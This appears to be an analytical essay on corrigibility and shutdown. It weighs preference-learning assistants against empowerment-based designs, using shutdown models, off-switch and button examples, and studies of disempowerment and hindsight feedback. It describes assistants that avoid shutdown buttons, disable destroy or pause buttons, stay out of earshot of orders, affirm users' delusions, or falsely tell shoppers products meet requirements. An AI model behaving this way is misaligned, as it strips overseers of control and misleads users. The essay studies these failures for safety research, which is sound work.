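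In one system out of ten, the programmers got a sign wrong and the assistant calculates $2+52\theta$ instead. It is still unsure about $\theta$, but the risky action looks better to it for either value, so no advice from the person can change its choice. In 5 percent of cases the system is faulty and $\theta$ is 1. The outcome is then worth $-50$, which lowers the average by 2.5. Since no outcome is worth more than 2, the average is negative whatever the person does. Adding a shutdown instruction doesn't help, because the faulty assistant expects at least 2 from continuing and 0 from stopping.

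Carey then hard-codes the assistant to obey shutdown. The person can now recommend the safe action every time and order a shutdown if the assistant ignores the recommendation. A working system earns 1 and a faulty one earns 0, for an average of 0.9. But if the faulty assistant can avoid the situation in which the instruction works, the losses return. A large reward for shutting down makes every assistant shut down, including those that work. Setting the shutdown reward equal to what the assistant would have earned by continuing succeeds if avoiding the shutdown button reduces the assistant's reward, but fails if avoiding it increases that reward even slightly.

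Checking the assistant's model against the person's orders may not reveal the error either. Carey considers an assistant that obeys for a trial period, then acts on its own only if it predicted the orders accurately. If its model treats two different actions as one, it can predict every order and still carry out the wrong action afterward. He concludes that shutdown should depend on a small module whose code people can verify, and that the rest of the system should have no incentive to damage or avoid that module.

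### Options as a reason to defer

Heitzig and Potham derive deference without any estimate of the person's actual goal. In their main example, a person wants the robot to do either A or B but gives the wrong answer with probability $\epsilon$ each time. The robot commits to act once it has received the same order $k$ times in a row, which means one order and $k-1$ confirmations. If the answers conflict, the process starts again. The person's capability to get what they want is

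$$C_k=\frac{\gamma_h^k(1-\epsilon)^k}{1-\gamma_h^k\big(1-(1-\epsilon)^k-\epsilon^k\big)},$$

where $\gamma_h$ is the discount for delay. More confirmations prevent mistakes but take time. With an error rate of 10 percent and $\gamma_h=0.99$, the best $k$ is 2, so the robot asks for confirmation once. The last column uses their preferred exponent, $\zeta=2$.

| $k$ | Confirmations | Capability for each goal | Power in bits |
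|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 0 | 0.891 | 0.67 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.964 | 0.89 |
| 3 | 2 | 0.958 | 0.88 |
| 4 | 3 | 0.941 | 0.82 |

The difference between one confirmation and two is small enough that modeling details can reverse it. In the 2025 version, Heitzig and Potham didn't discount the first round of questions, and the same error rate led the robot to ask twice. A higher human error rate also doesn't always lead to more questions. With the 2026 formula, the robot obeys at once at an error rate of 1 percent and asks twice at 40 percent. At 49 percent it again obeys at once, because it would learn very little from the confirmations of someone who is almost guessing.

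These figures are for a robot whose objective counts only the person's present power. If the objective also counts the person's later power, the robot has a further reason to delay an irreversible action, since the person keeps the choice for longer. It must still obey eventually, because an order it never carries out gives the person no power to attain the goal.

A preference learner would ask too. If A and B are equally likely, the expected discounted chance of giving the person what they want is $C_k$, so an assistant that maximizes this chance also chooses $k=2$. Heitzig and Potham contrast their robot with one that maximizes channel capacity, which would have no reason to ask. Their robot improves on that one by modeling human mistakes, which preference learners also do.

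The two approaches behave differently when the learner is already confident about the person's goal. Suppose it is 99 percent sure that the person wants A, but the person orders B. If the learner assumes that the person gives the wrong order 10 percent of the time, one order raises the probability of B from 1 to 8 percent, a second raises it to 45 percent, and a third to 88 percent. A learner that is completely certain of A will never do B, however often the person asks. Heitzig and Potham's robot does B after two consecutive orders, whatever the person wanted before.

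The best reply for defenders of empowerment is that deference based on options remains even when the assistant is certain about goals. In this example, it also lowers the score only slightly when the assistant is right. An assistant that is certain of A and does it in one step, without asking, scores 0.99 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. Asking for one confirmation scores 0.964 in either case, so asking is better if the assistant's certainty is misplaced more than about 2.6 percent of the time.

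Critics can answer that the robot stays deferential only because its designers never let it become certain. In 2025 Heitzig and Potham wrote that they wanted the robot to be corrigible, meaning it accepts correction, and therefore assumed that people's goals might change at any time. The unlearning step described earlier has much the same effect on a preference learner. If it caps the learner's confidence in A at 97 percent, acting at once scores at most 0.960, so the learner asks.

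A hybrid that replaces the equal weights on goals with learned probabilities doesn't automatically keep the protection. As its confidence in A approaches certainty, B's weight approaches zero and the assistant loses its reason to ask. Keeping a fixed empowerment term preserves that reason, but brings back the dilemma of how much weight to give the term.

#### Commitments

An order works only if the person can predict how the robot will respond to it. Heitzig and Potham prove that, with a perfectly rational person, a robot that fully maximizes their metric does best to commit at the start to the policy it would have followed anyway. Because the person then knows how the robot will react, they can pursue every goal at least as well as before, so their power can't fall. The proof assumes that the robot can bind itself, that the person understands the commitment, and that no goal depends on whether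 the robot makes one.

In practice a robot can't communicate its whole policy. Heitzig and Potham imagine a robot with a limited number of buttons, each of which it can label with one behavior. The robot groups the possible goals and finds a behavior for each group, so that the buttons together cover the goals as well as possible.

A preference learner would give more weight to the goals a person is more likely to have. Suppose there are two buttons and three goals, with probabilities of 60, 35 and 5 percent, and each goal needs its own behavior. The learner labels buttons for the first two goals and can satisfy the person 95 percent of the time. Heitzig and Potham's robot counts all three goals equally, so it rates that pair the same as the worst pair, which works only 40 percent of the time. But if the learner's probabilities are wrong, it may leave out the person's actual goal.

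#### Pause and destroy buttons

Heitzig and Potham also ask whether their robot would let a person pause or destroy it. The robot has a button for each and can disable either one. A working button gives the person one more outcome they can bring about, but they lose the robot's help when they press it. The robot assumes that the person will pause it with probability $p$ and destroy it with probability $q$ at each step.

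For most parameter values, the robot leaves the pause button working, because a pause is temporary and the person can reverse it. It disables the destroy button because its objective counts all the power the person would lose if its help were gone forever.

For example, suppose the person can attain 100 goals with the robot and 90 without it, the discount for later power is 0.99, and $\xi\eta$, the product of the two inequality parameters, is 1. The formulas imply that the robot keeps the pause button if $p$ is below about 9 percent. If $p$ is 1 percent, it keeps the destroy button only if $q$ is below about 0.08 percent. The 2026 proof states people's power in bits, but its formulas fit numbers of goals, as in the 2025 version. If each button added a full bit instead, the robot would always keep the pause button and would keep the destroy button for $q$ up to about 0.4 percent.

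The robot becomes less willing to accept a pause as people come to depend on it, so this source of deference weakens the more useful an assistant believes it is. If the person in the example could attain only 50 goals without the robot, the limit on $p$ would fall from 9 percent to about 1 percent. Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that a robot that considers itself very empowering might disable both buttons.

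In the off-switch game, deference is valuable because a press is evidence that the robot is doing harm. The model also leaves this out, because $p$ and $q$ are fixed and the robot treats the buttons as random events. Suppose its world model is wrong, and the person can attain 90 goals with the robot and 100 without it. The robot still disables the destroy button. The person would be right to keep it paused, but if the robot expected them to try, it would disable the pause button too. Carey's objection therefore applies to a power metric as well as to a learned reward. Defenders can reply that what people can do is easier to model correctly than what they want, but a shutdown mechanism has to work even when the robot's model is wrong.

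### A rule that instructions override

Designers who trust neither incentive can add the rule of deference described earlier, under which a valid instruction determines what the assistant does. If the rule covers every instruction, the empowerment term has no influence once the person has said exactly what to do, so a hybrid and a preference learner that both have this rule would do the same thing.

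Few designers would want an assistant to defer in every case. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) distinguishes a corrigible agent, which defers to people with legitimate authority, from a submissive one, which also follows malicious instructions. According to the paper, designing agents that defer to legitimate authority while resisting misuse is an unsolved problem. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) requires agents to respect shutdown requests only in specified circumstances, because different behavior may be desirable in others.

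Someone has to specify when an assistant should not defer to an instruction. Suppose a user tells a robot to block a hallway, which would trap a bystander. A designer could list forbidden instructions in advance, train a model on people's judgments of harm, or void any instruction that reduces a bystander's power by more than a set amount. With the last option, the empowerment measure determines which instructions count, so it may have more influence as an exception to the rule than as a term in the objective, and its errors would affect the user too.

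#### What the assistant does before anyone speaks

Even a complete rule leaves an assistant much to decide. For example, someone who asks a coding agent to fix a bug hasn't said which files matter to them or which changes they would want to be able to undo.

The assistant's unprompted behavior can also determine whether the person gets to give an instruction at all. In the off-switch game, a robot that is 95 percent sure of its action, and thinks the person decides wrongly 10 percent of the time, expects 0.90 from acting and 0.85 from waiting. If it must obey any order it hears, it gains 0.05 by staying out of earshot. A hybrid has a reason to stay within earshot because being able to give it commands increases the person's empowerment. If it would obey any of eight commands, the increase is up to 3 bits, so an empowerment weight above about 0.017 outweighs the 0.05 gain. Heitzig and Potham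 similarly expect their robot to improve communication with people so that it can ask for confirmation and make commitments.

A small weight on empowerment can't protect against Carey's sign error. His faulty assistant estimates the average value of the risky action at 28. If the ability to order a shutdown is worth 1 bit of empowerment, the weight must exceed 28 to stop the assistant from avoiding the shutdown button, although the safe action is worth only 1. In systems without the error, a weight that high would make empowerment matter much more than the task.

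Heitzig and Potham's proposal to use power as a limit on a goal-pursuing assistant avoids this problem, because the limit still applies when an error in the learned reward favors crossing it. This is probably the strongest case for combining empowerment with a rule of deference. But the limit still needs all the inputs of their metric, which makes it far from the small verified module that Carey wants.

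A preference learner could instead have a second rule that forbids it to prevent or avoid instructions. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) presents a method for making an agent accept shutdown. According to the paper, the method works with any goal, whereas the off-switch result needs an agent that already tries to maximize a person's utility. For language models, such a rule would probably come from training. *The Veto Variable* (2026) describes Christiano's argument that rewarding deference and penalizing shutdown avoidance during training could plausibly make deference stable. If either method works, a preference learner would stay where it can hear instructions without needing an empowerment term.

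The two designs would still differ in the help they give before anyone speaks. In the earlier hallway with four doors, carrying the person to door 1 gave the overconfident preference learner a success rate of 60 percent, and clearing the furniture gave the hybrid 80 percent. Now give both assistants a rule that they must stop when told. If the learner sets off for the wrong door and the person objects in time, it puts them down and clears the furniture instead. When people object in time with probability $v$, the learner's success rate is

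$$0.6+0.4\times0.8\,v.$$

This exceeds 80 percent once $v$ is above 0.625. So if people usually notice a mistake and can stop it, the preference learner does better than the hybrid despite being overconfident. The empowerment term helps when people notice too late, or when the assistant has already done something they can't undo.

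## Whether learned preferences already protect people's control

Critics of hybrid designs can argue that a separate empowerment term would count control twice. If people value control over their own lives, that is one of their preferences, and a good preference learner will already weigh it against speed, accuracy and everything else they want. For example, a person who has to stop an assistant from carrying them to the wrong door may also resent that it picked them up without asking. If they say so, a preference learner can learn to ask first.

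This argument depends on the assumption that people's feedback reflects how much they value control. Researchers can now partly test that assumption with records of how people use and rate AI assistants.

### Disempowerment in real conversations

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, examined 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's AI assistant, from one week of December 2025. They call a person situationally disempowered to the extent that the person has inaccurate beliefs about reality, makes value judgments that don't reflect their own values, or acts against those values. This differs from having low empowerment measured in bits. A prisoner who understands their situation and acts on their own values isn't disempowered in this sense, despite having few options, but a millionaire misled by an assistant is. Deferring to someone else or losing a skill one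 no longer needs doesn't in itself count as disempowerment.

A transcript rarely reveals a person's values, so the researchers mostly rated the potential for disempowerment. They compare this to a doctor's power over a patient. The doctor controls the patient's access to medicines and much of what the patient knows about their own health, but whether the patient is actually disempowered depends on how the doctor behaves.

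One Claude model filtered out conversations where the issue hardly arises, such as purely technical work, and ones where the user had malicious aims. A stronger model rated the rest from none to severe. More than 95 percent of its ratings were within one level of a human's rating, which is a loose standard on a four-level scale. Anthropic published these approximate rates in its summary of the research.

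| Potential for | What counts as severe | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Reality distortion | The assistant confirms delusions or makes up information | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Value judgment distortion | The user systematically leaves moral judgments to the assistant | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Action distortion | The user hands over many decisions and actions in different areas of life | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |

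Moderate or severe disempowerment potential of at least one kind appeared in about 8 percent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in less than 1 percent of conversations about software development. In the severe cases, Claude confirmed users' beliefs that they were under surveillance, called their partners toxic or narcissistic, and wrote romantic messages that users apparently sent unchanged. The users had usually asked for this, and Anthropic describes them as voluntarily giving up control while Claude went along with it.

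Signs of actual disempowerment were rarer. Users appeared to have adopted distorted beliefs in 0.048 percent of conversations and to have acted against their own values in 0.018 percent. Both figures are probably too low, since people who regret following an assistant's advice may never return to the conversation to say so.

### What users and preference models reward

To find out whether people dislike such conversations, Sharma and colleagues analyzed more than 500,000 other conversations that users had rated thumbs up or thumbs down. Those with moderate or severe disempowerment potential received a higher share of thumbs up than the average conversation. This pattern was consistent across all three types of distortion and across topics.

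A developer who trained an assistant on these ratings might therefore teach it to disempower people. However, users rated whole conversations, and nobody knows how they would have rated a different answer to the same question. People who leave ratings may also differ from other users, and the ratings don't include the views of other people affected, such as a partner whom Claude called toxic.

Developers usually train an assistant against a preference model, or reward model, whose scores may differ from raw ratings. Sharma and colleagues tested one trained to favor helpful, honest and harmless answers. They used Claude to write 3,600 conversations that ended with an opening for a disempowering answer, such as a request to be told what to do, and kept the 360 most likely to produce one. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote 32 answers to each, and another Claude model judged which answers supported disempowerment.

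The test used best-of-N sampling, in which the preference model scores N answers and the experimenters keep the highest-scoring one. A larger N means stronger optimization. If the preference model had learned to protect people's control, the share of disempowering answers among the selected answers should have fallen as N increased.

Disempowerment potential neither fell nor rose substantially. The preference model did not strongly favor disempowering answers, although the thumbs-up rates might have suggested it would, but it did not robustly discourage them either. It sometimes scored a disempowering answer higher than an available alternative without disempowerment potential.

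This is limited evidence against the claim that ordinary preference training already protects people's control. The researchers chose prompts that were likely to cause problems, and their automated judge sometimes classified answers inconsistently for no apparent reason. Sonnet 4.5 had presumably already been through preference training, which may have removed some of the answers the preference model would have penalized most.

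In one example from the paper, it is also hard to say which answer respects the user's control. A tired user with a report due at 5 p.m. hasn't eaten and asks the assistant to "just decide for me". One answer orders them to stop, eat and then work for 45 minutes. Another also suggests eating first, but says the user knows their own situation best and asks what sounds more doable. The first counts as disempowering, yet the preference model scored it 0.84 and the second −0.14. If these scores follow the usual model of comparisons, about 73 percent of people would prefer the first answer. An empowerment bonus large enough to reverse that ranking would make the assistant hand back a decision the user had clearly asked it to make, which conflicts with a rule of deference.

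Sharma and colleagues conclude that standard preference training may not be enough, and they propose preference models that explicitly include empowerment as a training signal. But they warn that users' approval could reflect "a robust human desire to defer".

Their proposed signal differs from the empowerment term of a hybrid design. Both answers leave the tired user free to eat, work or do something else, so the user has the same channel capacity after either one. Effective empowerment could detect some of the problem. Someone who always does exactly what the assistant tells them would score 0 bits, but so would someone who gladly follows good advice.

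### Two explanations for users' approval

Defenders of hybrids can argue that approval given on the spot undervalues control, so the designer must add what is missing. Suppose $c$ is how much control an answer leaves with the person, and $h$ is everything else that matters about it. On reflection, the person would value the answer at $h+wc$, where $w$ is how much they care about control. Their immediate rating is

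$$\tilde r=h+\alpha w c,$$

where $\alpha$ is the share of that concern that affects the rating. A preference learner that sees only these ratings can learn the product $\alpha w$, but not $w$ itself.

If $w=1$ and $\alpha=0.2$, the learner gives control a weight of 0.2, and adding $0.8c$ corrects the error. But $w=0.2$ and $\alpha=1$ would produce the same ratings. In that case the person cares little about control, and adding $0.8c$ gives it five times the weight they want. A designer can't tell from thumbs-up rates which case applies, so can't use them to justify any particular empowerment weight.

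Critics can accept that $\alpha$ is low for a click at the end of a chat but attribute this to the type of feedback. *Constructive Alignment* separates short-term wants from longer commitments and values, and a quick rating may mainly capture the wants. If people gave their judgments later, or after more thought, $\alpha$ might be close to 1. The learner could then infer from those judgments how much people value control, without a formula for empowerment. Sharma and colleagues similarly list preference learning from long-term outcomes among the interventions worth investigating.

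Their ratings data partly supports the critics. When users showed signs that they had acted against their own values or adopted value judgments that weren't their own, the share of thumbs up fell below average. But these signs often included expressions of regret, so the researchers were partly selecting conversations that users already disliked. Users who had adopted false beliefs still rated their conversations above average, so later feedback may not help if the person never discovers the mistake.

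### Feedback after the outcome

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, tested the critics' remedy by training assistants on judgments that people might make once they knew the outcome. They distinguish a conversation's value as the user foresees it from its value in hindsight. In simplified form,

$$V_{\text{foresight}}=\mathbb{E}_{s\sim b_H}[U(s)],\qquad V_{\text{hindsight}}=\mathbb{E}_{s\sim P_W}[U(s)].$$

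$U(s)$ is how well the user's later choices turn out if the world is in state $s$. The user's belief after the conversation is $b_H$, and the probability distribution from a separate world model that predicts outcomes is $P_W$.

Suppose a shopping assistant persuades someone that a television is 90 percent likely to have 8K resolution, when it doesn't. If the purchase is worth 1 with that feature and −1 without it, the user expects a value of 0.8 but gets −1. An assistant trained on immediate ratings gets higher ratings by making the user more optimistic. Hindsight feedback removes that incentive, even if the world model is sometimes wrong about the outcome, as long as the model doesn't rely on what the assistant told the user.

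Liang and colleagues used a large language model to simulate customers, the results of their purchases and their feedback. They trained one version of a shopping assistant on simulated immediate feedback and another on simulated hindsight feedback, then tested both with 200 people. Each person had a requirement, such as 8K resolution, and relied on the assistant to learn which products met it. Participants rated the assistant after deciding whether to buy, and again after those who bought had learned whether the product met their requirement.

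| Measure | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on hindsight feedback |
|---|---:|---:|
| Immediate rating, out of 5 | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Hindsight rating, out of 5 | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility, from −1 to 1 | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 0.64 | 0.23 |

True utility is −1 for a product that doesn't meet the requirement and 0 for no purchase. For a product that does meet it, utility is the lowest price of any such product divided by the price paid. The immediate ratings are almost equal, so a developer relying on them would have had no reason to choose the assistant that served people much better.

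In one example, the assistant trained on immediate feedback claimed that two televisions had 8K resolution when neither did. The assistant trained on hindsight feedback correctly told the customer that none of the options had it. By the definition in *Who's in Charge?*, the first assistant distorted the customer's view of reality. Hindsight feedback corrected this without an empowerment term, which is good evidence for the critics.

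The experiment is less informative about control over decisions. An assistant that told customers which television to buy, and was always right, would score perfectly on true utility. Hindsight feedback would teach it to leave the choice to customers only if, looking back, they cared about how they had made the decision as well as how it turned out.

Some evidence also shows how people revise their ratings in everyday use. Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Stayin' Aligned Over Time*, built a browser extension that asks people to rate conversations with AI assistants. If a later email closely matches a conversation's topic, the extension shows the conversation again and asks for a new rating. Over two weeks, eight people rated 71 conversations twice, on average 44 hours apart.

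Trust changed in 40 of the 71 conversations and fell in 32 of those. One participant had confidently told colleagues about a workplace policy as ChatGPT described it, then learned that the policy no longer existed. Another became more critical of supportive answers after the repeated questions made them notice that the assistant habitually affirmed whatever they said.

The average fall in trust was statistically significant ($p=0.045$), but the changes in relevance, accuracy, clarity and harmfulness were not. With five comparisons and only eight people, the result for trust could easily be due to chance. The second prompt also asked participants to consider whether they would change their rating, which may have encouraged revisions. Gebreegziabher and colleagues didn't train a model on the delayed ratings, and none of the five measures concerned control.

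Neither experiment therefore shows that delayed feedback teaches an assistant to value people's control. But the shopping study shows that the timing of feedback can change what a preference learner learns, so a failure with immediate ratings doesn't prove that a separate empowerment term is necessary.

### Losses that people don't notice

Defenders of empowerment measures can still point out that people can't report losses they never discover. In the shopping study, participants who bought nothing received no further information before their second rating. If an assistant wrongly tells a customer that no television meets their requirement, the customer may leave satisfied and stay that way, so their hindsight rating would not reflect the lost option. An empowerment measure could detect the loss if it used the store's actual stock and accounted for what the customer knew.

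Critics could propose giving evaluators more information. Liang and colleagues also trained an assistant in simulation with "oracle hindsight", in which the evaluator sees all the hindsight information. An evaluator who knew about the suitable television would penalize the false answer. This works for a shop with three products, but a conversation about a career or a marriage closes off far more possibilities than anyone could list. Someone has to decide which missed options the evaluator should see, and the designer of an empowerment term makes much the same decision when choosing which variables count.

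### Whether preferences should be the target

People can also change so much that their later judgment is no better a guide than their earlier judgment. Tan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) make this point as part of a broader objection in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*. They argue that people construct their preferences from deeper values and reasons, and that these values may not fit on a single scale. A reward function can still work for a narrow task such as buying groceries, where people readily trade quality against cost, but it is unlikely to represent what is good for a person across their whole life.

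Annotators also usually make a narrow judgment, such as how well an answer follows instructions. They can judge an answer helpful, honest and harmless without considering who should make the decision, which may help explain the best-of-N result.

Tan and colleagues regard better-informed preferences as a partial solution. An assistant could aim for what people would want if they knew more or thought longer, which is close to what critics of hybrids hope to learn from delayed feedback. This works when people change their minds because they have learned something, but it doesn't settle what to do when their values drift, when they deliberately adopt a new way of life, or when they adapt to an addictive or oppressive environment.

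Someone who has let an assistant write all their personal messages for two years may no longer want to write any themselves. If a developer asks for their considered opinion, they may sincerely approve of the change. An assistant that aims to satisfy their current preferences may even have a reason to encourage it. The developer could also consult the person's preferences from two years ago, but would then need to decide how much weight to give them.

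Empowerment has one advantage here. Channel capacity doesn't fall merely because a person stops wanting to use an option, although effective empowerment can.

The objection can also apply to empowerment. A hybrid with an empowerment weight relies on the single scale that Tan and colleagues question. An empowerment measure also cannot distinguish someone who has freely given up an option from someone whose environment has worn down their wish to use it.

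Tan and colleagues favor a third standard, under which AI systems would follow norms suited to their social roles. The people affected should negotiate and agree on these norms. For a general-purpose assistant, the standard would be the ideal of a good assistant. Similarly, doctors must respect a patient's autonomy and also act in the patient's interest.

Such a norm could treat a wish to defer differently depending on the stakes. It might let the assistant decide when a tired person should eat, but require it to ask what the person really wants to say before writing a message that ends a relationship. It could also make exceptions for emergencies. Sharma and colleagues warn that immediate safety should come before empowerment when someone is in acute crisis. An empowerment term with a fixed weight cannot make that exception.

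Role norms require people to agree on what a good assistant does, but people may disagree about when it should decide for someone. The assistant also has to learn how to apply the norms. A developer could ask annotators which of two answers better respects the user's right to decide, then train a preference model on their judgments. Tan and colleagues would want to keep these judgments separate from annotators' overall preferences, but the algorithms that learn from overall preferences could also learn from these judgments. The training signal that Sharma and colleagues propose could take this form, and it would protect people's control through a learned norm without calculating how many options they have.
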